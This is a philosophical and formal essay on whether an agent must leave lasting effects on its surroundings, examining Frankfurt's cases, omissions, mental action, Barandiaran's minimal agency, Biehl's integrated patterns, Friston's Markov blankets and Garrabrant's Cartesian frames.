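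The goal of some living agents is their own persistence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry describes an account of "minimal agency" by Barandiaran and colleagues, on which an agent is a unified entity, distinguishable from its environment, that does something by itself in accordance with a goal. Such an agent regulates its exchanges with the environment and maintains itself through its metabolism. A bacterium qualifies because it acts to continue its own existence. It has to change the water around it, for instance by absorbing nutrients, but only the bacterium has to last. Thermostats and present-day software don't qualify because they have no metabolism.

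### An argument from the nature of action

The definitions leave open whether there is a good reason to require lasting effects. One natural argument has four premises:

1. Agents act.
2. To act is to make a difference.
3. The difference lies outside the agent.
4. The difference outlasts the act.

If all four hold, every agent leaves a lasting effect on its surroundings. However, "agents act" can mean that every agent does act or only that it can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on agency defines an agent as a being with the capacity to act, which a person in dreamless sleep still has. Franklin and Graesser mention the sea squirt, which acts during one part of its life and not during another. If an agent needs only the capacity to act, the argument can show at most that every agent could leave a lasting effect.

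### Watching and refraining

Suppose a night watchman spends a year watching a warehouse's cameras, and no thief ever comes. Nobody outside knows he is there, so he deters no one. At the end of the year, the warehouse and its stock are just as they would have been if he had stayed at home. Yet he has been guarding the warehouse all year, and that seems to be something he did. If so, an agent can act without changing how things turn out.

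The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave a similar example in 1978, which Di Nucci quotes at length in *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt*. A driver coasts downhill, pulled by gravity alone, and never touches the controls because he is satisfied with the car's speed and direction. Frankfurt argues that the car still moves under the driver's guidance, because he was "prepared to intervene if necessary" and was in a position to do so more or less effectively. On this view, a movement is an action because the agent guides it while it happens, and guidance requires only the ability to make corrections, even if the agent never has to make one.

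The watchman could have made a difference. If a thief had come, he would have stopped the theft, and the goods would still be in the warehouse a year later. He therefore meets the capacity reading of the requirement, even with a long interval. He does not meet the actual-effect reading, because the effects he does have, such as warming his chair and drinking the company's coffee, have nothing to do with guarding. He would have the same effects if he ignored the cameras and read a novel all night.

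Another of Frankfurt's examples, from 1969, is also a problem for the capacity reading. Black wants Jones to kill Smith and is ready to manipulate Jones's brain if Jones is about to decide against it. Jones decides to kill Smith for reasons of his own, so Black never has to intervene. Frankfurt used the case to argue that a person can be responsible for something he could not have avoided. It also shows that an agent can bring about an outcome without making a difference to whether it happens. If Jones had been about to decide otherwise, Black would have stepped in and Smith would still have died, so a description that records only whether Smith is alive would be the same whatever Jones was inclined to do.

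Di Nucci denies that Jones would be the killer if Black took over, since Jones would then have no more control than a baton in a policeman's hand. But Smith would be dead in either case, so this doesn't show that Jones's acting on his own changes the outcome. The cases do differ under a more detailed description, because Black stays idle in one and interferes in the other. The premise that acting makes a difference therefore holds if any difference counts, but fails if the difference must be to the outcome the agent brings about.

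Deliberate omissions raise a further problem. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry, a university announces cuts and three staff members protest. Mary wears a T-shirt with a slogan, Terry writes to the local paper, and Larry stays away from the department's holiday party. All three seem to exercise their agency, but Larry does so by not attending.

An omission is not always some other action done in its place. Larry could have missed the party by going to a bar, but also by sleeping through it, and people can refrain from laughing at a joke by staying still. Maria Alvarez proposes that the power to act is a two-way power, to do something or not to do it, so Larry uses the same power in staying away as he would have used in going. Randolph Clarke keeps the usual view that an intention must cause an action, and holds that Larry's intention explains why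 he did not go, much as an intention explains a movement. Carolina Sartorio objects that an omission is often best explained by the person's not having formed an intention to act. Someone may fail to help a friend move house because she never formed the intention to help, without ever intending not to.

Whichever account is right, an omission can make a difference. Larry's absence left an empty chair at the party, and his colleagues may have remembered it for years. But this is a difference only relative to a baseline in which Larry goes. If the baseline is inaction, a pure omission is identical to it and so has no effect by definition.

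Using the omitted action as the baseline solves this problem but introduces another. At every moment there are countless things Larry isn't doing, such as competing in the Olympics, and each would have changed something. Philosophers usually count a failure to act as an omission only if the person was in some sense supposed to act, though they also allow for refraining, as when someone holds back from striking an opponent. Measuring the effects of omissions therefore requires knowing which alternatives were real options for the agent, and a record of what physically happened doesn't show this.

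### Actions that stay inside the agent

Suppose a woman lying awake multiplies 17 by 24 in her head and gets 408. Her act has made a difference, because she now knows the product. But the difference is inside her, and nobody could notice any change in the bedroom. This is an objection to the premise that the difference an act makes lies outside the agent.

Its defenders could deny that mental arithmetic is an action. On the standard theory in philosophy, an action is something the agent does intentionally under at least one description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on agency explains why this makes mental action puzzling. To think a particular thought intentionally, a person would have to intend to think it, and so would already have its content in mind. For reasons like this, Galen Strawson concluded that thoughts are hardly ever actions. Alfred Mele replies, about decisions,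 that a person need only intend to settle the question, without intending any particular answer. The same reply works for the arithmetic, because the woman intended to find the product without intending to think "408".

Her thinking also affects the room physically, since her brain gives off heat and some molecules end up where they otherwise would not have been. But in any description coarse enough to be useful, the room is the same as if she had multiplied 17 by 25. A defender could also draw the boundary more tightly, so that the agent is only the part of her that decides and her memory belongs to the surroundings. The product she remembers would then be an outside effect, and possibly a lasting one. The premise would then hold, but only because of where someone chose to draw the boundary. If the boundary were at her skin, the same person would not meet the requirement.

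A more plausible defence is that she could have got up and written the answer down. Most people would meet the capacity reading this way, but someone who is completely paralysed and can still do sums would not. Whether that person could affect anything depends on what is in the room, since with a suitable brain scanner the same thoughts might change what appears on a screen. Franklin and Graesser hold that agency is relative to an environment, so they could accept that the person becomes an agent when somebody brings in the scanner. It seems more natural to say that the person was an agent all along and that the scanner gave them a way to affect the room. If mental acts are actions, an agent need not have any outward effects, brief or lasting.

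Even ordinary physical actions may not include their outward effects. The philosopher Donald Davidson described a man who flips a switch, turns on the light and, without knowing it, alerts a burglar. For Davidson these are three descriptions of one action, the movement of the man's body. "We never do more than move our bodies", he wrote, and "the rest is up to nature." If the boundary is the man's skin, the action is part of the agent, and the lit room is one of its consequences. Other philosophers locate the action further inside the agent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on action, they argue that a person whose fingers are suddenly paralysed can still try to move one, so the trying must be distinct from the movement.

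Davidson's view shows that one can say what makes something an action without mentioning its outward effects, though it doesn't show that any action lacks them. For example, a movement that turns on the light would still have been an action if the bulb had blown.

### A world that is reset every night

Suppose a player is a character in a simulated town and runs on the same computer as the town. During the day she builds a bridge and trades horses. At midnight a technician restores the whole town, including her memory, to its state at dawn. If a lasting effect is one that survives until the next day, she never leaves one, and she has no capacity to, because the reset happens whatever she does.

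She still seems to be an agent. Suppose a second computer runs an identical town that nobody resets. At noon the two players are doing the same things for the same reasons. If an agent's effects had to last until the next day, the player in the second town would be an agent at noon and the player in the first would not, solely because a technician resets the first town twelve hours later.

For Franklin and Graesser, whether a robot with cameras is an agent depends on its environment, and a defender of the requirement could say the same of the player. But darkness prevents the robot from sensing anything, while the lack of lasting effects leaves the player able to see, plan and build as well as her counterpart until the midnight reset. Researchers who classify AI systems also don't treat resets as disqualifying. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel include AlphaGo among the systems they profile, though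 this program for playing the board game Go starts each game from an empty board.

If the player were instead a person outside the simulation, she would remember the bridge after the reset. That memory would be a lasting effect in the agent. It would count as a change to her surroundings only if the agent's boundary excluded her memory.

If an effect must last a day, the requirement excludes the player, whose bridge stands for only hours after it is finished. One way to save the requirement is to shorten the interval, since the bridge does outlast the act of building. But if any interval will do, the fourth premise adds almost nothing to the third. In a model with discrete time steps, an action at time $t$ first affects the surroundings at $t+1$, so every outward effect lasts at least until the next step. A one-step interval would therefore require only that agents affect their surroundings.

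The interval could instead depend on the agent's goal. The player needs the bridge to stand until she has crossed it, and a reset at midnight doesn't interfere with that. This is more reasonable than a fixed interval, but it makes duration part of the goal, and many goals require an effect to last only a short time. A singer who wants to hold a note for ten seconds has succeeded when the ten seconds are over.

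Whether the thermostat meets the requirement depends on the baseline used to measure its effect. On a cold night it keeps a room at 20 degrees, which is no change from the starting state, but the room would have fallen to 12 degrees if the thermostat had never switched the heating on. The inaction baseline counts preventing that fall as a large effect, so it is the better measure here, as it was for the vase that an agent saved from breaking.

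The thermostat's effect still fades. Suppose the room is 8 degrees warmer than an unheated one when someone turns the thermostat off at nine in the evening, and this gap halves every three hours. By midnight the gap is 4 degrees, and by nine in the morning it is half a degree, too small to show on a thermometer marked in whole degrees. The thermostat could maintain its effect for years only by renewing it. Sometimes it does have a lasting effect, for instance if it keeps the pipes from freezing and bursting. But Franklin and Graesser count it as an agent because it affects the temperature it later senses, which it would do equally well in a house with no pipes.

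Aristotle's distinction between making and acting helps explain why the fourth premise seems plausible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on action, he held that making succeeds when a product exists apart from the activity, such as a repaired fridge (the entry's modern example). Acting in the proper sense succeeds through the activity itself, as when someone acts justly or keeps a promise. In the twentieth century, Hannah Arendt distinguished labour, which meets biological needs in an endless cycle of producing and consuming, from work, which creates lasting products such as tools, houses and paintings. Her third category, action, is how people reveal who they are to others through words and deeds, and it is ephemeral unless a community preserves it in things like sculptures and tales.

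The fourth premise describes making, or what Arendt calls work, much better than it describes action in general. Aristotle's distinction concerns what counts as success, so it doesn't prove that some acts leave nothing behind. Keeping a promise may change a friendship for decades, but the promise is kept even if both people forget it the next day. The act therefore doesn't need a lasting effect to be an act or to succeed.

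### Lasting effects without agency

Leaving a lasting effect is not enough to make something an agent in the narrower sense of something that senses, acts and pursues a goal. A meteorite can leave a crater that lasts for tens of thousands of years, but it isn't an agent in this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on agency notes a very broad sense in which things act on each other whenever they enter into causal relations, so that agency is "virtually everywhere". The meteorite is an agent in that sense, but so is everything else that causes anything.

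The capacity reading excludes the meteorite for a different reason. It compares the results of at least two actions open to the system, and a falling rock has no options. The reading therefore depends heavily on the phrase "actions open to the system", which already assumes some way of telling an agent's options from things that merely might happen to an object. For example, a boulder balanced on a ridge could roll into either of two valleys and stay there for centuries, but it doesn't choose between them.

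An effect can fail to be an action even when it comes from an agent's body and desires. In Davidson's example, a climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands slip. His desire and belief caused the movement, and if the other man dies, the effect is permanent. But the climber did not choose to let go or do so intentionally. On Frankfurt's view, he did not guide the movement. Other philosophers have observed that if he had been letting go on purpose, his hands would have adjusted to a stickier rope, but in this case they would not have.

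Frankfurt's test therefore concerns what would happen if something interfered with the movement while it was under way, and it sets no condition on how long the results last. But compensating for interference isn't enough to make a movement someone's action. Carter repeats Frankfurt's example of a pupil that widens when the light fades. The movement is purposive in Frankfurt's sense, because a mechanism adjusts it to circumstances, but it is not something the person does. Frankfurt distinguishes guidance by the agent from guidance by a mechanism inside the agent that "cannot be identified with the agent". Applying that distinction to a physical system requires first knowing which of its mechanisms make up the agent.

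## Finding an agent and its actions in a physical system

A physical law describes how each state of a system leads to the next, but it doesn't specify which parts of the system, if any, are agents. In Conway's Game of Life, every cell follows the same rule, whether it belongs to a moving shape or to empty space. To find an agent there, someone has to say which variables belong to it and which events are its actions.

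In *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, Biehl (2018) argues that an agent makes things happen, but if the laws of physics determine everything, with or without an element of chance, there is nothing left for it to make happen. So either the laws leave something open or there are no agents. Biehl assumes that the laws leave nothing open but looks for agents anyway, because regions of space that contain people clearly differ from regions that don't, for example by usually being more dangerous, even though the same laws hold in both.

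### A boundary the system makes for itself

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) sets three conditions for being an agent. The system must distinguish itself from its surroundings (individuality), be an active source of its interaction with them (interactional asymmetry), and regulate that interaction by a norm of its own, which it can meet or fail to meet (normativity). Under this account of minimal agency, mentioned earlier, a bacterium is an agent but a thermostat is not.

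Individuality rules out boundaries that exist only because an observer finds them useful. A table, a pen and a lamp, for example, form a "workplace" because somebody groups them together. If every agent's boundary depended on an observer, that observer would need another observer to draw its boundary, and so on without end. Barandiaran and colleagues avoid this regress by pointing to systems that produce their own boundaries. The reactions inside a cell, for instance, build the membrane that holds them together, and few of them would continue without it.

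Interactional asymmetry is harder to state, because any two things in contact affect each other. The agent may not be the side that supplies the energy. Gliding to a target still seems to be something a bird does, even though the wind carries it and it steers with only slight movements of its wings. Checking which side's changes statistically predict the other's may also fail to identify the agent. Except for a split second at the edge, someone who dives off a cliff moves much like someone who falls, and a statistical test would probably not detect the difference without a large sample of nearly identical jumps.

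Barandiaran and colleagues therefore describe asymmetry as control over the terms of the interaction:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = F_Q(S,E) \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = G_Q(S,E) \qquad \Delta p = H_T(S)$$

Here $S$ is the state of the agent, $E$ the state of its environment, and $Q$ the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The first two equations treat the agent and the environment alike. In the third, the agent's state changes some of the conditions in $Q$, written $p$, during a limited interval $T$. The diver does this by pushing off the rock, which puts him in free fall. Gravity then determines nearly all of his motion, as it does for the person who slips.

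This condition requires little change in the surroundings. Some of the conditions in $Q$ are inside the agent, so it can modulate the interaction by changing itself, as a mussel does when it shuts its shell. Barandiaran and colleagues accept that, in extreme cases, a system may only be able to halt the interaction, and they require modulation at certain times, "but not necessarily always". They don't say that anything outside the agent must stay changed afterwards.

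Their verdicts on five cases show how the conditions work together:

| Case | Individual? | Source of the interaction? | Follows its own norm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell |
| Person with Parkinson's tremors | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kitten being warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes |

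Only the bacterium is an agent in its interaction with the environment. Its norm comes from its own chemistry, which stops unless the bacterium keeps finding energy. The definition requires an agent to help sustain itself by regulating this interaction, so the agent's actions must in some way affect the agent in return.

Barandiaran later argues in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025) that self-maintaining systems have their own form of causation, in which actions replace events, norms replace laws and goals replace equilibria. Neither paper provides a test that someone could run on a list of variables and their probabilities, but Biehl's work provides one for part of the problem.

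### Patterns whose parts support one another

Biehl looks for agents in Markov chains made of many variables, a class that includes the Game of Life. He defines entities, then their actions and perceptions. He leaves the pursuit of goals, which is also part of being an agent, to later work.

A fixed set of variables cannot define even simple shapes that move. A glider in the Game of Life is a group of five black cells that reappears one cell further along a diagonal every four steps, so it soon leaves all its original cells behind. One could identify the glider separately at each moment and then match the results up, but when two gliders collide and one emerges, it is unclear which of them it is. Biehl therefore uses spatiotemporal patterns, which give the values of some variables at some times and can include different cells at different times.

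Biehl proposes that a pattern is an entity if every part of it makes every other part more probable. His motivation is that partial living organisms are much rarer than whole ones, so finding one part of an organism makes it more likely that the rest is there. Soap bubbles also have this property, and Biehl accepts that not every entity is an agent.

To measure how well a pattern holds together, divide it into blocks and compare its probability with the probability it would have if the blocks were independent. For a pattern $x$ and a division $\pi$ into blocks $b$, the specific local integration is

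$$\mathrm{SLI}_\pi(x) = \log_2 \frac{p(x)}{\prod_{b \in \pi} p(x_b)}$$

A positive value means that the blocks occur together more often than they would by chance. A pattern might pass this test for one division and fail for another, so complete local integration takes the lowest value over all divisions into two or more blocks:

$$\mathrm{CLI}(x) = \min_\pi \mathrm{SLI}_\pi(x)$$

The pattern is an entity if this minimum is above zero.

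Biehl's simplest example is a world of two independent bits that never change. Suppose each is equally likely to start as 0 or 1.

| Pattern | Its probability | Division with the lowest SLI | Product of the blocks' probabilities | CLI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bit is 0 at times 1 and 2 | 1/2 | Time 1 and time 2 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Both bits are 0 at time 1 | 1/4 | First bit and second bit | 1/4 | 0 |
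| Both bits are 0 at times 1 and 2 | 1/4 | First bit and second bit | 1/4 | 0 |

The history of a single bit is an entity, because its value at one time guarantees its value at the other. The last pattern consists of two such entities, so dividing it into the two bits' histories gives an SLI of zero. The minimum across divisions matters because another division can give a positive SLI even when the pattern is not a single entity. Dividing this pattern into four separate values, for example, gives 2 bits.

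The same calculation works with noise. Suppose a bit flips with probability 0.1 at each step, as in the earlier example of a decaying bit. The pattern "0, then 0" has a CLI of $\log_2(0.45/0.25)$, about 0.85 bits. For "0, then 1" it is $\log_2(0.05/0.25)$, about −2.3 bits. No pattern that includes a flip is an entity, so a flip ends one entity and may begin another.

Biehl says that the calculation this method requires is unfeasible for large systems without significant approximations. Even a pattern of ten values can be divided in more than 115,000 ways. The result also depends on the probabilities of the starting states, not only on the dynamics. If the constant bit were certain to start at 0, its history and every part of that history would have probability 1, so its CLI would be zero. A deterministic world with only one possible starting state therefore contains no entities by this measure.

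An entity doesn't have to affect anything else. The constant bit counts as an entity because its parts support one another, even though it never influences the other bit.

### Whether an entity's action must have an outside effect

*Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns* (Biehl and Polani, 2017) describes two ways to define an action, only one of which refers to an outside effect.

One formal account defines actions and perceptions using the perception-action loop, in which an agent's memory $M_t$ and its environment $E_t$ influence each other at each step. Two memory states count as the same action if they have exactly the same influence on the next state of the environment. An action in this sense is a difference the agent can make to its surroundings one step later. Similarly, two environment states count as the same perception if they have the same influence on the next memory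 state. If the memory never influences the environment, all its states fall into one group, and the agent has only one action.

Entities need a different definition because an entity is a complete history, with the results of its actions already in it. Biehl and Polani start from the observation that people call an event an action when its source is hidden from them or they don't understand it well. Nobody calls a sunrise an action, because its mechanism is familiar and predictable. They then define actions as events that nothing in the entity's surroundings could have predicted. An entity $x$ performs an action at time $t$ in a trajectory that has positive probability if there is another entity $y$ such that:

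1. $y$ occurs in a different trajectory that also has positive probability.
2. $x$ and $y$ occupy the same variables at time $t$.
3. Everything else in the two trajectories is identical at time $t$.
4. $x$ and $y$ differ at time $t+1$.

None of these conditions involves the surroundings after time $t$, so an entity can perform an action that has no outside effect, brief or lasting. For example, a constant bit that stays at 0 performs an action at every step, because it could have been a bit that stays at 1 in the same surroundings. Biehl and Polani can accept this odd result because they don't require actions to have a purpose.

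A system can also have a lasting outside effect without performing an action under this definition. For example, a relay might close whenever someone presses a button, and stamp a permanent mark on paper each time it closes. The button alone determines the relay's next state, so in the same surroundings the relay could not have done anything else, and it therefore performs no action. Under the perception-action loop, however, it has two actions, stamping and not stamping.

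A thermostat can heat a room with or without performing actions, depending on how it switches on and off. Suppose the heater is part of the thermostat and the surroundings consist only of the room's temperature. A thermostat that is on below 20 degrees and off above it never performs an action, because the temperature determines its next state. A thermostat that turns on below 19 degrees, turns off above 21 and otherwise keeps its current state does perform an action whenever the room is at 20, because it could be either on or off.

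Biehl and Polani connect their definition to non-heteronomy, which means not being determined by the environment. They measure it by the conditional entropy $H(M_{t+1} \mid E_t)$, the average uncertainty, in bits, about the agent's next state when the environment's current state is known. In the perception-action loop, this quantity is above zero exactly when some entity performs an action at $t$. With $n$ possible alternatives, it is at most $\log_2 n$ bits. It is zero for the relay and one bit for the constant bit. It measures how far the surroundings determine the agent, but not whether the agent affects them.

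Outside traces can even prevent an action. Suppose a deterministic chess computer is working out a move, with no input, while a screen in the room shows everything in its memory. Anyone who read the screen could calculate the computer's next state, so the computer performs no action. If someone switches the screen off and no other trace of the memory remains outside, the computer can act again. Biehl and Polani note that an observer who once knew the difference between the two entities must have forgotten it by time $t$. In a deterministic world, an entity acts only if its surroundings don't contain a full record of its state, which is almost the opposite of the persistence requirement.

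The definition has two weaknesses. First, Biehl and Polani concede that it makes every truly random event look like an action. They hope that a better choice of entities, or a definition of goals, will exclude such events. Second, entities can act by occupying different variables, as when two gliders that start in the same block of cells head off in different directions. Their surroundings then consist of different cells, so it is unclear how to compare what happened in them.

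### Markov blankets

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle draws the boundary another way, by dividing a system's coordinates into four groups. For a bacterium, the internal coordinates $\lambda$ might describe its chemistry, the sensory coordinates $s$ its receptors, the active coordinates $a$ its swimming motors, and the external coordinates $\psi$ the water around it. The sensory and active coordinates together form the Markov blanket, which separates the internal coordinates from the external ones.

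Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, find two different definitions of this blanket in Friston's work and related papers. One concerns direct influence. External coordinates don't directly affect how internal or active ones change, and internal coordinates don't directly affect how external or sensory ones change. The other concerns probability. If $p^*$ is the distribution of states in the long run, then

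$$p^*(\psi, \lambda \mid s, a) = p^*(\psi \mid s, a)\, p^*(\lambda \mid s, a)$$

In words, once you know the present state of the blanket, learning the internal state tells you nothing more about the external state.

Biehl and colleagues show that neither definition implies the other. In one of their examples, four quantities influence one another at constant rates. The internal and external quantities never interact directly, but they remain correlated even when one knows the blanket. In another example, the internal and external quantities interact directly, but the influences balance so that the correlation disappears.

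An agent with memory can satisfy the first definition but not the probability equation. Suppose a squirrel buries a nut and remembers where. Its paws are now empty and it is looking elsewhere, so you can't tell where the nut is from the present state of its paws and eyes, but you can from its memory. The squirrel's brain interacts with the soil only through its senses and muscles, as the first definition requires, yet the equation fails. The same problem arises for other agents that leave lasting effects and remember them, unless their sensory or active coordinates still carry the information.

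Neither definition requires an agent to affect its surroundings. The active coordinates may influence the external ones, but two halves of a system that never interact can also satisfy both definitions.

### Objections to the free energy principle

Friston's larger claim is that the internal coordinates of a system with a Markov blanket appear to infer what is outside it. In the original version, the internal state encodes a belief $q(\psi \mid \lambda)$, a set of probabilities for the external coordinates. The free energy is

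$$F(s,a,\lambda) = -\ln p^*(s,a,\lambda) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(\psi \mid \lambda)\,\|\,p^*(\psi \mid s,a,\lambda)\big]$$

The first term of $F$ is larger when the system's state is less probable. The second measures how far the encoded belief is from the correct probabilities, and is zero only if they match. Friston argued that the internal and active coordinates move as if they were reducing $F$, and that the belief therefore matches the correct probabilities.

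Biehl and colleagues give counterexamples to both steps. In some systems that satisfy both blanket definitions, no belief encoded by the internal coordinates alone makes the motion fit the formula. In others a suitable belief exists, but it can be arbitrarily far from the correct probabilities. The original proof shows only that the mismatch doesn't change as the internal and active coordinates change, which doesn't establish that it is zero, because a constant mismatch can have any size.

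Some later versions of the theory also rule out certain circulating motions that link the different groups of coordinates. Biehl and colleagues show that combining this restriction with the first blanket definition stops the active coordinates from directly influencing the external ones, and the sensory coordinates from directly influencing the internal ones. The four groups then form a chain, from external to sensory to active to internal. Biehl and colleagues question whether it still makes sense to call the middle groups "sensory" and "active".

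Friston, Da Costa and Parr replied in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2021) that these points concern an early formulation. Biehl and colleagues themselves say their counterexamples don't apply to newer versions, in which the belief depends on the most probable internal state given the blanket. But that state is a function of the blanket alone, so they ask in what sense the inside of the system, rather than its surface, encodes the belief. They also say their results leave open whether the general ideas are worth pursuing, and don't affect models that simply assume an agent that minimizes free energy.

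Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, test the newer argument on simple linear systems with noise. They find that the argument's conditions hold only for a narrow range of parameters, and that systems in this range lack the asymmetry between perception and action that is normal in living things. They also find that a central step equates the motion of a system's average state with the average of its motions, but the two are not always equal, even in these systems.

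In their published comment *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) accept that Aguilera and colleagues found a real ambiguity in how earlier papers described the motion of a system's most probable state. But they argue that the critique misinterprets free energy and its first term, especially where each reaches its minimum. The reply defends the meaning of the equations but leaves open how many real systems satisfy their conditions.

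The term "Markov blanket" comes from statistical modelling, where a variable's blanket is the set of other variables needed to predict it. Bruineberg and colleagues argue in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022) that treating such a blanket as a real physical boundary of an organism requires a further assumption that isn't part of the mathematics.

### Whether agency depends on a frame of reference

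If an agent's boundary can be drawn in many ways, there may be no single answer to whether something is an agent. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue for this conclusion in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They adapt four conditions for agency from Barandiaran and colleagues, and claim that each depends on a prior choice. Together, these choices form a frame of reference.

The first choice is where to draw the boundary between the agent and its surroundings. When a person feels their way with a stick, the stick could be counted as part of the agent or not. Someone describing a learning program could include its whole neural network or only the last few layers, and quantities such as the program's best policy can change with the choice.

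Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causal variables one uses to describe it. A bird is the source of its wings' flapping, while a wall hit by a wrecking ball is not the source of its fall. But Abel and colleagues cite work on finding agents in causal models, where one set of variables reveals an agent and another, equally plausible set does not.

Goals raise a different problem, because one can describe any system with outputs as pursuing some goal. A rock might have the goal of rolling downhill, and a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees might have the goal of doing that. In reinforcement learning, a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour. Separating meaningful goals from meaningless ones therefore requires a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations.

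Finally, an agent must adapt, meaning its inputs must influence its outputs. A fixed rule that assigns an action to each input is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if adapting means responding differently to the same input than before.

Abel and colleagues call their argument philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work. They claim only that the source of action depends on the variables in some cases, and that many systems are adaptive in one frame and not in another. This doesn't show that every system is an agent in some frames and not in others. A system must meet all the conditions to be an agent, so if it fails one of them in every frame, it is never an agent. The broken thermostat may have a goal in some frames, but its output never changes, so it isn't adaptive in any frame that requires a change.

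The choices may also be less arbitrary than Abel and colleagues say. Barandiaran and colleagues would reject the rock's goal because the rock does nothing to keep itself in existence, while a cell does. Abel and colleagues could answer that treating self-maintenance as the mark of a real goal is itself a choice, but a choice can have good reasons. They leave open how to choose a frame, and mention the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that it is most useful to understand certain systems as agents. If one frame predicted a system's behaviour much better than the others, that would be a reason to prefer it.

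Whether an effect counts as lasting depends on the choice of boundary, baseline, level of description and length of time. Of these, only the boundary is among Abel and colleagues' four choices.

### The observer's description and the system's own dynamics

Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, try to separate what an observer reads into a system from what the system does by itself. They say an agent must contain a loop in which the system compresses its microscopic details into a few large-scale variables, and these variables then constrain what the microscopic parts do. The bacterium *E. coli*, for instance, responds to a rise in temperature by suppressing genes for respiration, in anticipation of a loss of oxygen. Horibe and Suzuki don't suggest that the large-scale variables add new physical forces.

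They describe two gaps. The internal gap is the difference between the state the system anticipates and the state that occurs, which the system uses to correct itself. The external gap is the difference between the system's own dynamics and an observer's model of them. For example, an observer might say that a bacterium climbs a chemical gradient as efficiently as possible, and be right until conditions change and the bacterium reorganizes itself.

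For Horibe and Suzuki, a system is an agent if and only if it has this loop and organizes itself towards its own ends rather than ends imposed from outside. A rolling stone has no loop. A Watt governor, which regulates an engine's speed with spinning weights, has feedback but doesn't compress information. Braitenberg vehicles, simple machines whose sensors drive their motors directly, look purposeful only to an observer. Large language models have the loop but are not agents, because engineers chose the objectives that shaped it. Horibe and Suzuki count a bacterium as a minimal agent and place humans at the top of the scale.

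Horibe and Suzuki's account doesn't require an agent to have the effect it anticipates, let alone a lasting one. They discuss people with chronic fatigue syndrome, whose bodies, they say, correctly anticipate a demand for energy but can't meet it. They hold that agency persists when regulation fails like this, because the system is still trying to close the internal gap.

The external gap is less central to Horibe and Suzuki's account than it first appears. They characterize agency by a system's ability to sustain such a gap, but they also allow that an observer could in theory describe a system's dynamics completely. The gap would then vanish, and they say that how the dynamics arose would matter instead. Some of their evidence that living systems reorganize themselves comes from evolution. When experimenters reversed the usual relation between temperature and oxygen, *E. coli* evolved to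 weaken its response, and a line of fruit flies kept in the dark for 1,400 generations lost some of its ability to see. Both changes happened in a lineage over many generations, so they don't show that a single bacterium or fly can rebuild its own dynamics.

If a definition of agency relies on a system's origin, the system's present dynamics may also not be enough to determine whether it is an agent. Suppose a chemist built an exact copy of a bacterium to carry out a task of the chemist's choosing. The copy would behave just like the original and affect the surrounding water in the same way. If being designed disqualified the copy as an agent, nobody could discover this by examining the two cells, even with complete knowledge of their physics.

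## Defining agency by choices and their consequences

Instead of searching a physical system for an agent, one can start with the choices an agent has and work out what each would lead to. Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, does this with a table. Each row is an option for the agent, each column is a way the surroundings might be, and each entry is the world that results from combining the two. One of his examples concerns an agent that doesn't know the weather:

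| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Carry an umbrella | Umbrella, rain | Umbrella, sun |
| Leave it at home | No umbrella, rain | No umbrella, sun |

A Cartesian frame over a set of worlds $W$ is a triple $C = (A, E, \cdot)$, where $A$ is the set of the agent's options, $E$ is the set of possible environments, and the function $\cdot$ maps each option $a$ and environment $e$ to a world $a \cdot e$. The name recalls Descartes because each frame separates the agent from its environment, as in AIXI. But a frame is only one way of dividing up the world, and many frames can share the same set of worlds. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, each world is a complete history, and the agent need not be an object that persists through it.

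### What an agent can ensure, control and observe

An agent can ensure a property of the world if one of its options guarantees that property in every environment. It can prevent the property if one of its options rules it out in every environment. If $S$ is the set of worlds that have the property, then

$$\mathrm{Ensure}(C) = \{S \subseteq W : \exists a \in A\ \ \forall e \in E,\ \ a \cdot e \in S\}$$

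$$\mathrm{Prevent}(C) = \{S \subseteq W : \exists a \in A\ \ \forall e \in E,\ \ a \cdot e \notin S\}$$

The agent controls $S$ if it can both ensure and prevent it. In the table above, the agent controls only whether it carries an umbrella. By carrying one, it can ensure that it has an umbrella or the sun is shining, but it can't prevent this, because the sun may shine whatever it does.

Observation is the ability to make a choice depend on the state of the world. An agent can observe whether the world is in $S$ if, for any two of its options $a_0$ and $a_1$, it also has an option that gives the same result as $a_0$ in worlds inside $S$ and the same result as $a_1$ in worlds outside it. The agent in the table can't observe whether it is raining, because it has no option to carry an umbrella only in rain. If it could look out of the window first, the table would have two more rows, "carry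 an umbrella only in rain" and "carry an umbrella only in sun", and the agent could observe whether it is raining.

An agent cannot both observe and control the same set of worlds $S$ if there is at least one possible environment. Garrabrant shows that if an agent can observe $S$, every column lies either entirely inside $S$ or entirely outside it. To control $S$, the agent would need one row entirely inside $S$ and another entirely outside it, so every column would contain worlds both inside and outside $S$.

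Control is a demanding condition, as Garrabrant shows by adding a third environment to the umbrella example. In this environment, a meteor strikes before the agent is born, so every entry in the new column is the same world. If $S$ contains the meteor world, no row lies entirely outside $S$, and if it doesn't, no row lies entirely inside it. The agent therefore controls nothing, although it can still ensure that it carries an umbrella if no meteor strikes.

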